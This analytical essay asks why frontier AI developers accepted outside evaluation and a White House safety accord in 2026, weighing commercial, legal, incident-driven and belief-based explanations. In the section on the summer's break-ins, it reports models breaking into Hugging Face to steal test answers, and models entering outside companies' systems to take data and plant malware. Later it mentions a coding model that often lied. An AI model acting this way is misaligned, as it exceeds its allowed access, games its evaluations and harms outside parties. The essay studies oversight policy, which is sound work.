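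Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but it at first pointed to its evaluation of the older model. It later said that it had run more tests and that the system was safe to launch. These interpretations are Gallagher's, and her organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but the companies did not dispute in their replies that they released the systems without the published evidence she expected.

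### The summer's break-ins

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models took data from one company and left malware at another. Nobody noticed at the time, according to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Meta disclosed its own incident soon afterwards.

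Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public learned of these failures because companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, which would benefit from a system of licensed verifiers, but the point is fair, at least for the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own files.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

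Three days later, the House science committee held a briefing on loss-of-control incidents with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes. The White House had its own agreement before the end of the month.

### An accord without penalties

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support for it, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

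Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page document on 29 September. They promised to control their models' behaviour internally, to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to read the results. The document, which President Trump called "morally binding", contained no penalties or dates.

The dates came on 3 December:

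| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.

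Several signatories were already doing some of what the accord covers. The accord added little for Anthropic, which had promised embedded evaluators 17 days earlier. It matters more for SpaceX, whose AI arm, xAI, had not taken part in METR's joint assessment.

### What each explanation predicts

Commercial reward, the summer's incidents, new laws and leaders' convictions could each have made developers more cooperative. These explanations differ on when cooperation should have grown and which companies should have changed most.

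| Explanation | When cooperation should grow | Who should concede most |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial reward | As revenue grows, or before a large sale of shares | Companies that depend on business customers |
| Incidents | After July 2026 | Companies whose models broke into outside systems |
| Law | Before a law takes effect, or when one looks likely | All large developers, to a similar degree |
| Convictions | When leaders become more worried | Companies whose leaders are most worried |

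### Did money buy openness?

Revenue and access both rose over the whole period, but over shorter periods they often moved in opposite directions. METR's access shrank after its 2023 pilots while the industry was growing quickly, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in early 2026, after its annualized revenue had roughly doubled within a few months.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR used the model through an API, the connection that lets software use a model, and received only a small amount of extra information. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year. In the next quarter, revenue was 45% higher and Anthropic promised METR access like an employee's. The 45% rise seems too small to explain this change, because a far larger rise since 2023 had not produced it. This comparison exaggerates the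 change a little, since METR had seen much more during the joint assessment, but the June test is a good indication of what an ordinary product launch involved.

The *Frontier Risk Report* was also poorly suited to winning customers for the companies that took part. Because METR avoided comparisons, a bank could not use the report to choose between Anthropic and Google. Companies might have hoped to look responsible by taking part, but a developer that wanted to prove it was safer than its rivals would have asked for a different kind of report.

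Differences between companies give the commercial explanation mixed support. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has conceded the most. But Microsoft and Amazon also sell AI to businesses on a vast scale, and neither signed the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. They resell other developers' models as well as making their own, so they may have felt the accord was not aimed at them. But Nvidia signed, even though it mostly sells chips. If business customers were rewarding companies for accepting auditors, Microsoft and Amazon would have had more reason to sign than Nvidia.

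*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a subtler mechanism. Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few did, those companies "almost without fail" became more interested in those practices. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and calls the result a "race to the top".

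Competition for staff might explain how some safety practices spread. It is a weaker explanation for embedded evaluation, because Sam Altman promised the same access within days of Amodei's essay, long before Anthropic could have used it to hire anyone away from OpenAI. Altman may have expected to lose recruits later, or wanted to avoid looking worse than a rival in that week's news.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) suggests a less flattering commercial motive. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was ahead of OpenAI. The leading company has the least to lose if everyone slows down. The timing fits, since Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks after Amodei's essay. But this motive would make the leader want a slower race, not necessarily more inspection, and a warning that the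 product must improve more slowly seems unlikely to attract investors. Elon Musk also welcomed Amodei's proposal, even though xAI was behind.

### Did the incidents do it?

The incidents fit the timing much better, since most of the deepest concessions came within four months of the Hugging Face attack. Amodei named the attack as a reason for the new policy, and the accord's controls target models that enter systems they shouldn't. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also attributes the pressure for action partly to the large number of security incidents.

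The break-ins seem to have mattered only once the public knew about them. Anthropic's models had entered other companies' systems months before the company found out, and it made no concessions over the break-ins during that time. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the attack and that executives had pushed for faster testing. The staff's private warnings apparently achieved little, but public embarrassment helped to change the company's policy within weeks.

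Other facts are harder to reconcile with this explanation. The joint assessment took place before the summer, so developers were already cooperating with outsiders without a scandal forcing them to. OpenAI had the worst incident, yet Anthropic promised embedded evaluators first and had a team in place a month before OpenAI signed its agreements. Meta also had an incident but does not seem to have announced anything similar. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic three days before Amodei's essay, much closer to it than the July attack was, although the attack probably contributed to the alarm about his warning.

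### Did the law do it?

Three states had passed laws on frontier AI by the autumn of 2026:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act has similar rules from January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

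None of these laws required an outside evaluation in 2026, so compliance cannot explain why developers accepted one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate, less detailed document to satisfy it. The detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy therefore stayed voluntary, which allowed Anthropic to weaken them weeks later. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic was earning every eight minutes by July.

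Laws that are not yet in force may have had more influence. A developer that will need an auditor in 2028 has a good reason to find one early and to help decide what an audit involves. Anthropic observed in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The companies that experiment first will probably have a large say in setting those standards. However, Illinois passed its law in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the growth in cooperation.

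In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but its prospects in September were poor. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On the day of the industry accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

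Companies could still have worried about what would follow the midterm elections, then five weeks away. A voluntary accord is a natural way to reduce the demand for a law, and this one was the idea of a chief executive who had just been talking to the Speaker of the House. A company trying to avoid regulation would also choose terms like these, which let it pick its own auditor and impose no penalty if it fails. But the accord allows for later legislation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Fear of regulation also can't explain why Anthropic went well beyond the accord, or why Amodei called for binding federal rules in November.

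### Did leaders act on their beliefs?

Anthropic's founders have talked about catastrophic risk since before they had a product to sell, and their company has usually been the first to cooperate with oversight. It also refused the Pentagon's terms, at some cost to its business. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead many times. This is his account of his own company, but outsiders can check at least the Pentagon dispute.

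Beliefs also changed in 2026, which helps explain the timing. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. By September 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Hugging Face attack helped convince him, so it is hard to tell how far the change in beliefs was a separate cause.

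Musk's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that conviction about AI's dangers explains cooperation. He has warned about AI for more than a decade and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Yet xAI finished its safety framework late, broke one of its rules within a week by releasing a coding model that often lied, and stayed out of METR's assessment. Zuckerberg, who has worried much less in public, joined the assessment and drafted the accord. Anthropic's retreat in February is also difficult to attribute to conviction, because its leaders did not claim that the danger had shrunk and said instead that they could not hold back alone.

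No explanation can be ruled out, because there are so few companies and so much happened in one summer. The incidents probably contributed most to the sudden change in the autumn. The beliefs of Anthropic's leaders, and their existing relationship with METR, are a likely reason the company moved first and furthest. The prospect of regulation probably influenced the accord. The evidence that commercial reward increased access is the weakest, though there is strong evidence that commercial pressure caused the retreats.

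### Inspection without the power to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were giving METR unusual access to their internal models while abandoning or narrowly interpreting rules that could have delayed a release. This fits a pattern in which developers accept inspection more readily than anything that can stop a launch. The later concessions also fit, since neither Anthropic's embedded team nor the accord's auditors can block a model.

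Anthropic's promise to pause is the most revealing case because it lasted more than two years. The promise cost little while the company's models were far from the danger thresholds. As the models came closer, keeping the promise threatened to become extremely expensive, and Anthropic removed it. Inspection has not yet been tested this way, since no evaluator has published a finding that would make a frontier developer withdraw an important product.

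Developers sometimes choose to hold back a model. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But developers have been unwilling to give up the decision itself. The same is true of Amodei's plan, under which Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, but limits on the speed of progress would depend on agreement among companies and help from governments. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would include such limits, and says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following its principles voluntarily.

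Besides commercial pressure, another possible reason for this pattern is that the evaluators are not ready for more power. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that the model was probably unable to automate long research projects reliably, but relied partly on information from Anthropic. If METR had held a veto in June, it would have had to base any use of it on a test that was too easy to measure the model's limits.
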